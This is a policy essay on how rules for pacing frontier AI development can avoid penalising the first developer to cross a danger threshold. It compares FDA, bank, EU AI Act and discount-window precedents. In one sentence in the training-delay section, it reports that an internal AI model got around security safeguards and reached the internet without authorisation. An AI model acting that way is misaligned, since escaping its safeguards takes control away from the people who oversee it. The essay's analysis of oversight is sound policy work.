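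When the FDA reviewed the results in 2020, no completed trial had found that a new drug increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In a trial of saxagliptin, however, 3.5 per cent of patients on the drug were admitted to hospital for heart failure, compared with 2.8 per cent on a placebo. Other trials found large benefits that the companies had not been required to look for. Among patients who already had heart disease, empagliflozin cut deaths from heart and circulatory causes by 38 per cent. The original alarm over rosiglitazone had also weakened, and the FDA began lifting its restrictions on the drug in 2013 after experts re-examined a long trial.

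The requirement therefore imposed a heavy burden to guard against a danger that the new drugs mostly did not pose, but it also produced evidence that improved treatment. In 2018, an FDA advisory committee voted 10 to 9 to keep the requirement. In 2020, the agency withdrew the guidance and proposed a broader safety requirement without the fixed ratios. Under the proposal, companies would collect at least 4,000 patient-years of data on people taking the new drug and include more patients who are older or have heart or kidney disease.

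The FDA asked competitors for evidence without stopping all their sales, and that is the most useful feature for AI. Alder's crossing could similarly trigger a requirement that Birch and Cedar run a particular test, with a lighter standard for continuing development and a stricter one for release. AI tests take days or weeks rather than years, so the burden should be much smaller.

The FDA's approach had two weaknesses that an AI rule should avoid. First, diabetes drugs already on sale could stay on sale without meeting the new thresholds, while drugs under review had to meet them. Takeda had applied for approval of alogliptin a year before the guidance. The FDA found the drug's heart data inadequate in 2009 and approved it only in 2013, though heart data were not the only cause of the delay. An AI rule should cover models already on the market as well as new ones. Second, the FDA took more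 than 11 years to replace its guidance, so an AI rule should set a date for reconsidering the extra requirement.

### MetLife and the difficulty of singling out one company

Bank regulators tried something closer to an individual trigger. The Dodd–Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the Treasury Secretary. The council can place a non-bank company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability. It designated the insurers AIG and Prudential and the lender GE Capital in 2013, and the insurer MetLife in December 2014.

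MetLife sued, and a federal judge cancelled its designation in March 2016. She found that the council had departed from its own published guidance by not assessing how likely MetLife was to get into financial trouble. She also found that the council had assumed MetLife's failure would severely harm other companies without properly estimating their losses, and had refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed but dropped the case in 2018.

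The other companies also left the list. GE Capital sold most of its business and lost its designation in 2016, arguably a success because the company had become less dangerous. The council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018. In 2019, it decided to look first at risky activities across the industry and to designate a single company only if that approach failed and the expected benefits justified the costs. It removed both conditions in 2023, which made designation easier, but the list was still empty at the start of 2026.

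An individual trigger for AI would face similar problems. The company singled out has the strongest motive to sue, especially if its competitors are not bound. The council spent more than a year on the final stage of its review of MetLife, and the designation then lasted 15 months before the judge cancelled it. A legal fight of this length would last many times longer than any AI developer's lead. A regulator is in a stronger position if a statute defines the trigger and the regulator follows its published tests, since abandoning its own guidance was one of the council's main mistakes.

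One weakness of regulating activities across the industry is that the council can only recommend new standards for an activity to other regulators, which can decline if they explain why. An AI law based on sector-wide duties would have to give one regulator the power to impose them.

### Limits on computing power and capability

Some 2026 proposals do not depend on a developer first reporting a danger. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, would restrict how companies use their computing power. Each company would have to use at least 70 per cent of it to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable.

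Safety research is hard to tell apart from research that makes models more capable, so the project would generally require companies to publish the results and code from their safety share. A company that secretly used this share to improve its products would be doing work that its rivals could copy. Auditors with the same access as employees would check the shares. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outsiders, because either would let them turn customer use into development work.

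These limits create little first-mover penalty if they start on a fixed date, because a company doesn't trigger them by finding a danger. The AI Futures Project points out that they also give officials less room to favour one company over another. But they could be hard on a new developer with few customers, which would have to find users for 70 per cent of its computing power or leave it idle. In the project's illustration, the limits start when companies fully automate software engineering. If they start for everyone once one company reaches that point, the drafter again has to prevent false alarms and delayed reports.

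The project would also have the government measure models' capabilities on a common index and adjust the shares if progress were too fast. Other options include letting only older models help with AI research. In the long run, the project would prefer to limit risk itself, with independent assessors estimating the chance that each company causes an existential catastrophe.

Its example allows each company an average risk of about 1 per cent a month. Three companies at that limit for 17 months would together create a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, which the project still considers better than the 75 per cent it assumes for a race at full speed. A limit for each company is not enough to control the total risk, because if the number of companies doubled, each would have to halve its risk to keep the total about the same.

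OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on capability limits among themselves. In November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits with perplexity as the shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text, and lower scores are better. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for safeguards before each step up in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

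The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the figures behind the idea. OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training data, and reports the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, where perplexity is the number of equally likely fragments that would leave a model just as uncertain at each step.

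As with a threshold based on computing power, a developer can't avoid a limit based on perplexity by skipping dangerous-capability tests. But Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that each company measures perplexity on its own code, so the scores are not comparable. An outside evaluator could partly solve this by testing models on secret text that no developer had trained on. The evaluator would also have to measure loss per character, because models divide text into fragments of different lengths.

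Kaplan's other objection, which is harder to overcome, is that perplexity measures what a model has learned in pre-training, but later training can make the model much more capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. If a rule limited only pre-training, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers and actions. Kaplan warns that this might be more dangerous. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan had made a similar criticism of limits on training computation, also using o1 as an example. Perplexity is therefore better as an early warning that a model needs testing than as the only limit.

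OpenAI's proposal would also affect the leader first. If Alder reaches an agreed limit before the industry has adequate safeguards, it has to wait while Birch catches up. Alder can keep some of its lead only if the agreement lets each developer proceed as soon as its own safeguards are ready. Neither OpenAI essay names an outside body to decide when safeguards are ready, and an agreement between the companies would face the antitrust problems described earlier. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted in October that OpenAI would struggle to get every frontier developer to agree.

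### Developers that the rule cannot reach

A sector-wide rule covers only developers in its jurisdiction. If an American law stops Alder, Birch and Cedar, a Chinese developer can continue, and anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the files needed to run it. This gap is most dangerous when the unregulated developers are close behind.

Current estimates of the gap range from about three to eight months. The AI Futures Project put the American lead over China at four to eight months in August 2026. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. A regulator should use the estimate for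 the ability its rule covers, because a model can be close behind in general and much further behind in hacking. Comparisons of public models also leave out whatever companies are using internally.

A single 60-day hold would use up two-thirds of a three-month lead if the foreign developer kept progressing at the same speed. Its progress might slow, though, because Chinese companies learn partly from the outputs of American models and from American research methods, and they would have less to copy during a hold. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. It also argues that a pause could extend the American lead if companies used the time to protect their models from theft. Both claims are forecasts by people who favour slowing down, and neither would justify repeated holds without checking how fast foreign developers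 were advancing.

*Coordinated Pausing* argued in 2023 that the worry about China was overblown, partly because Chinese companies seemed to have little incentive to build frontier models. That reason no longer holds. The paper also argued that a short pause would not give China enough time to catch up. This is still plausible for a single pause, but less so for a scheme that stops everyone each time a model fails.

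**Market-access conditions** can extend a rule to some foreign developers by making them meet the same requirements as domestic developers before they can sell in the country. The FDA's diabetes guidance, for example, applied to Takeda of Japan and Novo Nordisk of Denmark as well as to American companies. The EU's AI Act also applies to companies based elsewhere that offer their models in the EU.

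Such conditions work best on developers that want paying customers in a large market and run their models on their own servers. A government can forbid local cloud companies to host an unreviewed open-weight model, but it has little chance of stopping people from downloading it and running it privately. A ban on sales also doesn't stop a foreign developer from training the model or using it at home. Conditions on market access can therefore protect Alder from losing domestic customers to an unregulated rival, but they protect much less against the danger posed by the rival's model.

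**Conditional commitments** are meant to bring in developers that no single government can compel. According to Felstead, Anthropic said in 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company can make this kind of promise first without falling behind, because it doesn't have to slow down until others do. But every company can make the same promise and wait for the others to slow down first.

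Requiring every developer to join makes this problem worse. If six developers each have an independent 90 per cent chance of joining, the chance that all six join is only 53 per cent. If the commitment takes effect once five have joined, its chance of taking effect rises to 89 per cent. The condition should also require the leading developers to be among the five, because a pause that left out the most capable one would achieve little.

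The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 shows both the benefit and the drawback of such conditions. It could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that produced 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. This protected early members from acting almost alone. But after the United States stayed out, the protocol could not reach that share without Russia, and it did not take effect until 2005. AI companies could not wait that long for a reluctant developer to join.

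A domestic rule can start sooner if it lets the regulator shorten a hold when an unregulated foreign developer releases a model with the same dangerous ability. The regulator should make that decision itself, after testing the foreign model as thoroughly as it tested Alder's. Otherwise, exaggerated claims about a rival could free every domestic developer from the hold. The regulator should shorten the hold only if keeping Alder's model off the market no longer gives the public much protection.

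## Setting grace periods and start dates

A rule that binds every developer can still burden the first one to cross the threshold far more than the others. The difference depends on when each developer's waiting period starts and ends, which drafters often treat as a detail to settle last.

### Four clocks for one threshold

As before, Alder, Birch and Cedar would release on days 0, 90 and 180 if none of them had to wait. Alder loses $3 million for each day of delay and $7 million for each day of lost lead. The table compares four ways of making the three developers wait.

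| Clock | Alder releases | Birch releases | Cedar releases | Alder's lead over Birch | Cost to Alder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-day hold from each developer's own crossing | Day 60 | Day 150 | Day 240 | 90 days | $180 million |
| 120-day hold for the first developer, 60 days for the others | Day 120 | Day 150 | Day 240 | 30 days | $780 million |
| One release date for everyone, day 120 | Day 120 | Day 120 | Day 180 | None | $990 million |
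| 60-day freeze on all development from the first crossing, with no later hold | Day 60 | Day 150 | Day 240 | 90 days | $180 million |

The common release date costs Alder the most, although it sounds the fairest. Alder waits 120 days, Birch waits 30 and Cedar doesn't wait at all. An earlier date would cost Alder less but would be no fairer. If the date were day 60, Birch would still release on day 90 as planned, and Alder would lose $600 million, the same amount it loses when the hold applies only to Alder. Each day the common date is moved later, up to day 90, costs Alder another $10 million and its rivals nothing.

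This objection applies to a common release date for models, not to a common start date for a duty. If all three developers must have secure systems by 1 January, a developer that prepares in time does not lose sales or its lead.

A regulator may still need a common release date, for instance if hospitals and power companies need until day 120 to repair the flaws that such models can exploit. It can reduce the first-mover penalty by letting each developer release on day 120 or 60 days after its own crossing, whichever is later. Under this rule, Birch releases on day 150, and Alder's cost falls from $990 million to $780 million.

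The first hold can easily end up longer than the second by accident. Stern found that reviews of pioneering medical devices took 34 per cent longer. If Alder's review overran by the same proportion, a 60-day hold would last about 80 days. The extra 20 days would cost Alder $200 million unless Birch's review overran too.

The freeze protects Alder's lead by moving costs to Birch and Cedar. The public benefits less than it would from separate holds, because Birch releases its model on the day it crosses the threshold, before anyone has examined it. Alder's protection also depends on strict enforcement. If Birch kept working in secret, it would cross the threshold and release its model on day 90, and Alder's cost would rise to $600 million. Even if Birch worked at only half speed during the freeze, Alder would lose $390 million.

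The AI Futures Project suggests enforcing a temporary pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. It concedes that staff could still find more efficient ways to run models, and that companies might stockpile AI-generated training data to use after the pause. Starting each developer's hold when that developer crosses the threshold is therefore the better default, provided the regulator can establish when Birch crossed.

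### Waits before a model helps build the next one

These four clocks mainly delay sales. The waits that attracted most attention in late 2026 instead restrict how a developer uses a new model in its own research. In mid-November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what "pacing" AI would mean in practice. At the end of that month, an essay by Amodei, quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly more capable model to help improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human involvement or understanding.

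Amodei's wait affects a leader much as separate equal holds do. If Alder finishes training on day 0 and Birch on day 90, a 60-day wait lets Alder use its model for research from day 60 and Birch from day 150. Alder can sell its model in the meantime. The main risk for a leader is the agency's discretion. If officials doubled the wait to 120 days while Alder was waiting and returned it to 60 before Birch finished training, Alder would face the longer first hold shown in the table. A statute could prevent this by applying any extension to later models of the same ability, unless the agency finds that the reason for the extension no longer exists.

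Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security work, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) cites competitive and investor pressure as the reason the period is 14 days rather than the recommended 60 to 90.

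A rough calculation shows how strong that pressure could be. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At that rate, a developer that lost all of this help for 14 days would fall about seven days behind. Falling a week behind its rivals would cost Alder about $70 million. A 60-day wait would cost it up to $300 million if it waited alone, but only $90 million if every developer waited. The true figures should be lower, because a developer can keep using its previous model. Still, the comparison helps explain why a company might recommend a long wait for everyone while imposing a short one on itself.

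Häggström rejects that reasoning. He argues that a company that may be on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. He also thinks that 14 days is far too short. He calculates that the waits for six more generations of models would add up to only 84 days of delay, even if all progress stopped during each wait.

The gain may be smaller still. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The exact figures depend on a speculative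 forecast, but regardless of the forecast, a wait that covers only the newest model does little to disadvantage the leader or slow research when successive models are close in ability.

Delaying training sets a leader back more. Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Six weeks is nearly half of Alder's 90-day lead. In September, OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down for safety puts them at a competitive disadvantage (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training,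 urges AI guardrails*).

One option from the AI Futures Project sets a much longer wait, allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to conduct or assist AI research. Nine months is three times Alder's lead, but Birch and Cedar would wait just as long, so the order of the three companies would not change. Alder would lose one benefit of being ahead, the chance to use its newest model to extend its lead. That benefit is also the source of the danger, so the burden on the leader is justified. Customers would probably get each model before the company's own AI researchers did, which would give the public more warning than it has now.

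The nine-month rule also becomes stricter as progress speeds up, because a nine-month-old model is then further behind the newest one. The AI Futures Project expects the rule to allow faster progress early on than the project's proposed limits on computing power would, and slower progress later, when the project thinks the danger is greater.

Amodei's wait depends on whether a model has "significantly greater" capabilities, and Anthropic's on whether it "advances the frontier". Either test gives a developer a reason to describe a new model as a minor update. The nine-month rule avoids this problem by covering every model, but auditors would have to decide which tasks count as AI research. All three proposals also need to define when training finishes. Restarting the wait after every small update would lead developers to put off useful repairs, but never restarting it would let a developer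 greatly improve an old model and keep its old start date.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require a model to be available to the public for 90 days before it could help build its successor. Patel argues that a model too dangerous for customers is also too dangerous to build the next model. Under this rule, Alder could no longer avoid a release hold by keeping its model in-house and using it for research. If Alder also had to wait 60 days before release, it could not use the model for that research until day 150.

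If Alder released its model publicly, Birch could buy access and use it for AI research while Alder was not allowed to. Patel suggests that the public versions might refuse such work. Users often find ways around a model's refusals, so a legal ban on any frontier developer using the model for AI research during the wait would protect Alder more reliably.

### How banks get time after passing $10 billion

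Bank regulators usually impose new duties some time after a bank passes $10 billion in assets. The federal consumer protection agency takes over a bank's examinations only after the bank has reported assets above that level for four quarters in a row. The cap on debit card fees depends on a bank's assets on 31 December and takes effect the following 1 July. A bank that passes $10 billion in January and stays above it has almost 18 months to prepare. It can also delay the cap by another year if it cuts its assets below $10 billion just before the year ends.

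Emergency lending during the pandemic made many small banks temporarily larger in 2020. In November of that year, regulators allowed a bank that had under $10 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to keep using its 2019 figure for many rules until the end of 2021. This relief covered growth that regulators did not want to discourage.

The FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, is now also raising certain thresholds to reflect past inflation and tying them to future prices, under a final rule called *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds*. The National Law Review reports that the size at which a bank must meet the general annual audit and reporting requirements rose from $500 million to $1 billion, and the threshold for assessments of its financial controls rose from $1 billion to $5 billion. Crowe's *FDIC Final Rule Adjusts and Indexes Regulatory Thresholds* says further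 adjustments come every two years, or sooner if prices rise by more than 8 per cent. FDIC staff preferred this method partly because banks can see the schedule in advance.

The $10 billion thresholds for consumer supervision and debit fees are in the Dodd–Frank Act, so only Congress can change them. *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill* (Williams, 2026) reported a new Senate effort in September to index bank thresholds. In October, the Federal Reserve was planning to raise the asset sizes at which its tougher standards begin, according to *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026). Critics still object to the sudden increase in requirements at each threshold, as in *Bank asset thresholds are warping America's financial system* (Zywicki, 2026).

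Grace periods have not removed the incentive to stay below a threshold. Banks crowded below $10 billion in assets even though they had months to prepare for the duties that applied above that size. A grace period only delays a recurring cost. If crossing the threshold costs a bank $660,000 a year, a six-month grace period saves it $330,000 once.

For a hold on an AI model, a grace period has the opposite fault of removing too much. Suppose Alder could sell its model for 60 days after crossing the threshold before its hold began. The regulator would then take the model away from customers who already relied on it, after the most dangerous period had passed. Grace periods therefore suit continuing duties, such as annual audits, much better than holds.

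A regulator shouldn't wait for four quarters of high scores before deciding that a model has crossed the threshold. A bank whose assets briefly exceed $10 billion poses little extra danger, but a model that can break into hospital computer systems is dangerous from the first day. The regulator can instead average the model's results over many attempts in the same week, so that one lucky run doesn't count as a crossing.

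Indexing is more directly useful for setting a test's token budget. As running a model becomes cheaper, an attacker with the same money can buy more attempts, so a test with a fixed token budget will increasingly understate the danger. A regulator could fix the attacker's budget in dollars instead. A $10,000 budget buys 400 million tokens at $25 per million, and 800 million at half that price. The regulator could recalculate the token budget every six months on dates it announces in advance.

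### Models already on the European market

The EU's AI Act gives older models more time to comply than new ones. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. A company that had put a model on the EU market before that date has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply. A company that released a similar model on or after that date had to comply at once, although the Commission could not fine it until August 2026.

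For models released around the start date, this rewards the first developer. If Alder had released its model on 1 August 2025 and Birch had released an equally dangerous one on 3 August, Alder would have had two more years. Companies knew the date in advance, so they had a reason to hurry. Even so, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, both less than a week too late to get the extra time. This is only weak evidence that start dates are harmless, because the new duties did not require a hold and the fines were a year away. A rule that would cost Alder hundreds of millions of dollars would create a much stronger temptation to rush.

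A long transition also requires a clear distinction between old and new models. Under the Commission's guidelines, further training by the same company generally counts as part of the same model. Developers therefore don't have to start again after every small update, but an old model could become much more capable and still keep its later deadline. Under a capability threshold rule, an older model should lose its extra time when an update takes it across the threshold. Two years is also too long for a model that has already crossed it. Thirty days might be enough to add filters or restrict access, and the developer could suspend the dangerous functions if it needed longer.

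### Rushes and repeated extensions

A short deadline for existing models also reduces the reward for rushing, which is greatest when a rule exempts earlier models forever. If those models must comply within 30 days, Alder gains at most 30 days of exemption by rushing. Legislators can remove even that gain by exempting only models released before they announced the proposal. Tax authorities use this method when they expect people to move transactions ahead of a change. But developers must then prepare for a rule that legislators may still amend or reject, so the method suits simple duties better than complicated ones.

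Postponing a start date penalises developers that prepared on time. Suppose three developers must have new safeguards in place by 1 July. Alder spends $100 million to meet the date, while Birch waits and asks for more time. If the regulator postpones the date, Birch can copy Alder's safeguards for $20 million, which is $80 million less than Alder spent. Next time, Alder will wait too, and all three developers will tell the regulator that the deadline can't be met.

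American regulators have let start dates slip by years. In early 2017, the Department of Labor proposed moving the start of a rule on financial advisers' duties to their clients from 10 April to 9 June. InvestmentNews' *Delay of DOL fiduciary rule likely to extend beyond 60 days* correctly predicted more delay. Part of the rule took effect that June, but the department put off the rest until July 2019, and an appeals court struck down the whole rule before then, in 2018. Congress passed the REAL ID Act, which set federal standards for driving licences, in 2005 with a deadline in 2008, but airports did not begin enforcing it until May 2025.

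Sometimes the regulator causes the delay by failing to publish its requirements on time. If the duty starts only after publication, a slow regulator can postpone it indefinitely, but if it starts on a fixed date, developers may not know how to comply. A statute can solve both problems with a simple fallback standard, such as testing by an approved outside evaluator, which applies from the fixed date until the regulator publishes its requirements. It can also allow only one extension of a stated length, with written reasons, and limit that extension to the part of the rule that isn't ready.

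Starting with a small requirement makes it easier to refuse developers an extension. The AI Futures Project proposes first requiring companies to devote only about 5 per cent of their computing power to published safety research. The government would raise the share to something like 25 per cent once the arrangement was producing safety results without advancing capabilities too much. Developers can hardly argue that they need another year to prepare for the lower figure, and everyone learns how to run the system before the share rises.

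Extending a hold is different from extending a grace period. Anthropic will prolong its training delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by January, and it has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Tying the end of a hold to readiness is safer than setting a fixed date, but it exposes the leading developer to an open-ended loss unless the regulator has published in advance the conditions for ending the hold.

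### Danger during the grace period, and duties that start at once

Giving Alder time to comply doesn't reduce the danger its model poses in the meantime. An employee could misuse the model, or a foreign government could steal it, on the first day of a 90-day grace period. The delay before the grace period starts can be just as dangerous. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time people agree that AI has reached a milestone, it may already have passed more dangerous ones.

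Security against theft should therefore be in place before a developer crosses the threshold, especially since it takes too long to build afterwards. In recent months, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff into alignment, security and safeguards work. It is moving more than 100 others, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Even so, it wanted at least six more weeks before training its next model. If Alder started this work on day 0, its model would be poorly protected for much of the hold. A rule should require all large developers to reach the necessary standard by a common date, well before any of them is likely to need it. This puts the first developer at little disadvantage, since its rivals have to meet the same date.

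Several other duties should begin as soon as a developer finds a crossing, or can no longer rule one out:

- **Confidential notification.** Alder should tell the regulator within 72 hours, even if it has not finished its tests. The notice can be short and can state what remains uncertain.
- **Restricted access.** Only staff who are testing, securing or repairing the model should be able to use its dangerous abilities. If the danger is automated AI research, Alder should also stop using the model for that work.
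- **Preserved records.** Alder should keep its test results, training logs and messages about the crossing, so that a later investigator can establish when it happened.
- **No irreversible release.** Alder should not publish the model's files or give outsiders copies until the review is over.

None of these duties takes long to prepare for, and all except the restrictions on use would cost Alder far less than losing a day of its lead. The restrictions may cost more, especially if they interrupt work on the next model, but delaying them would leave the most dangerous use of the model unregulated.

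Other duties can reasonably come later. Alder might have 30 days to submit a full risk assessment and until the model's release date to publish a report. Annual outside audits can begin on the same date for every large developer. Safeguards against misuse by customers must work before customers get access, but Alder doesn't need them on day 0 if only its own staff can use the model. If a developer discovers the danger after the model is already on sale, it should restrict the dangerous functions immediately while it builds a permanent fix.

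## Making disclosure cheaper than concealment

A rule can require Alder to notify the regulator within 72 hours, but Alder will also consider who else might find out. Some of the first-mover penalty comes from the attention a report attracts, regardless of the duties that follow. Banking is an unusually good place to measure how much firms will pay to avoid such attention, because American banks have long passed up emergency loans for fear that somebody would notice.

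### Why banks avoided the Federal Reserve's emergency loans

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has a facility called the discount window that lends to banks that are short of cash. A bank that borrows early can avoid selling assets in a hurry, which also helps the rest of the financial system. But depositors and other lenders may take the loan as a sign that the bank is in trouble, so banks are reluctant to borrow. Economists call this reluctance stigma.

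The Fed's old rules made it reasonable to suspect that a bank borrowing from it was in trouble. Until 2003, the Fed lent at less than its target for market rates, and a bank first had to show that it had run out of private sources of money. The Fed then began charging sound banks more than the target rate and stopped asking why they needed the loan, but few borrowed. In August 2007, as credit markets seized up, the Fed halved the extra charge to half a percentage point, offered loans of up to 30 days and told banks that it would regard borrowing as a sign of strength, but they still avoided borrowing from it.

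At the time, the Fed kept borrowers' names secret but published weekly lending totals for each of its 12 districts, so traders could try to guess which borrower was behind a sudden rise. Banks had also seen depositors queue outside branches of the British mortgage lender Northern Rock in September 2007, after the BBC revealed that it had sought emergency support and the Bank of England confirmed the news.

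Stigma is hard to measure because a bank that avoids the Fed's discount window may simply have found cheaper money elsewhere. *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues, 2011) avoids this problem by studying a second facility. In December 2007, the Fed opened the Term Auction Facility, which auctioned mostly 28-day loans every two weeks to the same banks and against the same collateral as the window. All winning bidders paid the lowest successful bid rate.

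A bank that didn't mind using the discount window had no reason to bid above the window's rate in the auction. If it bid below that rate and won, it paid less than the window charged, and if it lost, it could still borrow from the window on the day the auction money arrived. Bidding above the rate only added the risk of paying more, so a bank that did so was probably willing to pay extra to avoid the window.

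Armantier and colleagues examined 1,540 bids that 185 banks made at 21 auctions up to September 2008, and found that 56 per cent were above the window's rate. Few of these bids were mistakes, since half of the banks that ever bid above the rate did so in at least two-thirds of the auctions they entered.

On average, the high bids exceeded the window's rate by 44 basis points, or 0.44 percentage points. Estimates from two private lending markets were similar, at 42 and 46 basis points. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the average across all three sources rose to 126 basis points, and the figure for the auction alone was 143. On a 28-day loan of $1 billion, 44 basis points cost a bank about $340,000, and 126 cost it about $980,000. These figures are minimums, because some banks might have paid more to avoid the window.

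Banks outside New York showed stigma more often, probably because outsiders can identify a borrower more easily in a smaller district. A bank's reluctance did not fall after more of its peers had used the window, so a regulator shouldn't count on Alder's report making it easier for Birch to come forward.

### Why the auction carried less stigma

Banks borrowed far more at the Fed's auctions than at its discount window. At the first auction, 93 institutions bid for more than $61 billion, and the Fed lent $20 billion. The Fed limited each bid to a tenth of the money on offer, so at least ten banks borrowed at any fully subscribed auction, and outsiders had little reason to single out one of them.

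Hu and Zhang (2025), in *Borrowing Stigma and Lender of Last Resort Policies*, argue that the auction's delay in paying out money mattered too. In their model, each bank knows its own condition better than outsiders do, and weaker banks need cash sooner. The weakest can't wait for the auction, so they go to the window. Stronger banks can wait, and the chance of a cheap loan attracts them to the auction. Outsiders then have less reason to worry about a bank that borrows there, which attracts still stronger banks. Some of them bid above the window's rate so that nobody will group them with the weakest. But the auction can also increase the window's stigma, because it draws away all but the weakest borrowers.

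Several banks borrowing together does not have the same effect if everyone knows they are doing it for show. In August 2007, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wachovia each announced they had borrowed $500 million from the Federal Reserve's discount window, and made clear they didn't need it. JPMorgan and Wachovia returned most of the money the next day. Thirty days later, total borrowing at the window had fallen back to $207 million.

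The eight largest US banks tried again in March 2020, when Schroeder and Dilts Marshall reported for Reuters that the banks would jointly use the discount window to reduce its stigma. The banks' trade group, the Financial Services Forum, stressed that its members were strong. This time others borrowed too, and within two weeks the total reached $50.8 billion, the most since April 2009, according to *U.S. banks borrow at discount window after Fed offers stigma relief* (Henry, 2020). The Federal Reserve (2022) concluded from a survey that its easier terms had helped to reduce stigma, but warned that the survey mostly covered the largest banks.

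Stigma still persisted. Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar (2024) found clear evidence of it in data from 2014 to 2024 in *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis*. They wrote in a summary of the work that it was especially strong during the pandemic and the banking turmoil of March 2023. Scott objects in *Hal Scott Statement on Stigma and the Discount Window* that the study has important limitations. Even so, the experience suggests that stigma is much easier for a regulator to prevent than to remove.

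### Nine banks and $125 billion

In October 2008, the US government went further and deliberately put strong and weak banks into the same rescue programme. On 13 October, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and other officials met the heads of nine of the largest US banks. *US Capital Purchase Program* (Lawson and Kulam 2021) reports that officials told them to accept a government investment "for the good of the country". All nine agreed in less than four hours. Paulson later said that, if necessary, the government would have made clear that they had no choice.

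The public announcement was milder. U.S. Treasury's *U.S. Government Actions to Strengthen Market Stability* (2008) stated that nine institutions had "indicated their intention" to take part. They received $125 billion of the $250 billion available, in amounts ranging from $2 billion for State Street to $25 billion each for Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo. If only troubled banks had accepted the money, accepting it would have identified them, and officials feared that this would destabilise the system further. Other banks could join on the same terms, and 213 institutions had received money by the end of the year.

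*An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions* (Calomiris and Khan, 2015) reports that healthy banks, which didn't need help, resisted limits on the dividends they paid to shareholders. Paulson may have let the payments continue so that every large bank would join. The programme was meant to strengthen banks, but it let them keep paying out money they could have kept as a buffer against losses. An AI regulator that needs every developer's consent could face similar pressure to weaken its safeguards.

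The programme did not hide which banks were weaker for long. By mid-January 2009, Citigroup and Bank of America had each needed another $20 billion from a separate programme. In February, the government tightened its limits on executives' pay at banks that had taken money. Calomiris and Khan report that these limits made banks more reluctant to apply and led many to repay early. Five of the original nine repaid in June 2009, while Citigroup took until December 2010, so outsiders could again see from the order of repayment which banks were stronger. Some stigma may therefore have returned, but the evidence is indirect, because a bank might have repaid simply to escape the pay limits.

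A shared reporting system for AI would be harder to leave if the duty to report were permanent and the same for every large developer. It should also not add burdens later that make participation look like a punishment.

### The case for charging self-reporters less

Sharing a procedure reduces the attention on any one firm. A regulator can also reward a firm for coming forward. Under Kaplow and Shavell's proposal, described earlier, self-reporters pay what they would pay on average if they kept quiet. This saves the regulator work.

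Suppose 40 of 100 companies break a rule, the fine is $10 million, and the authority investigates one company in five, or 20 in total. Each offender's expected fine is $2 million. Now suppose an offender that reports itself pays slightly less than $2 million. All 40 come forward, and breaking the rule still costs almost as much as before. The authority still has to investigate one in five of the 60 companies that stayed silent, but this takes 12 investigations instead of 20.

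In *Remediation and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (1999), the economist Robert Innes added that an offender who reports early can start repairing the damage sooner. With AI, this may be the largest benefit of self-reporting. If thieves have copied a model, an early report gives likely victims of the model's misuse more time to prepare.

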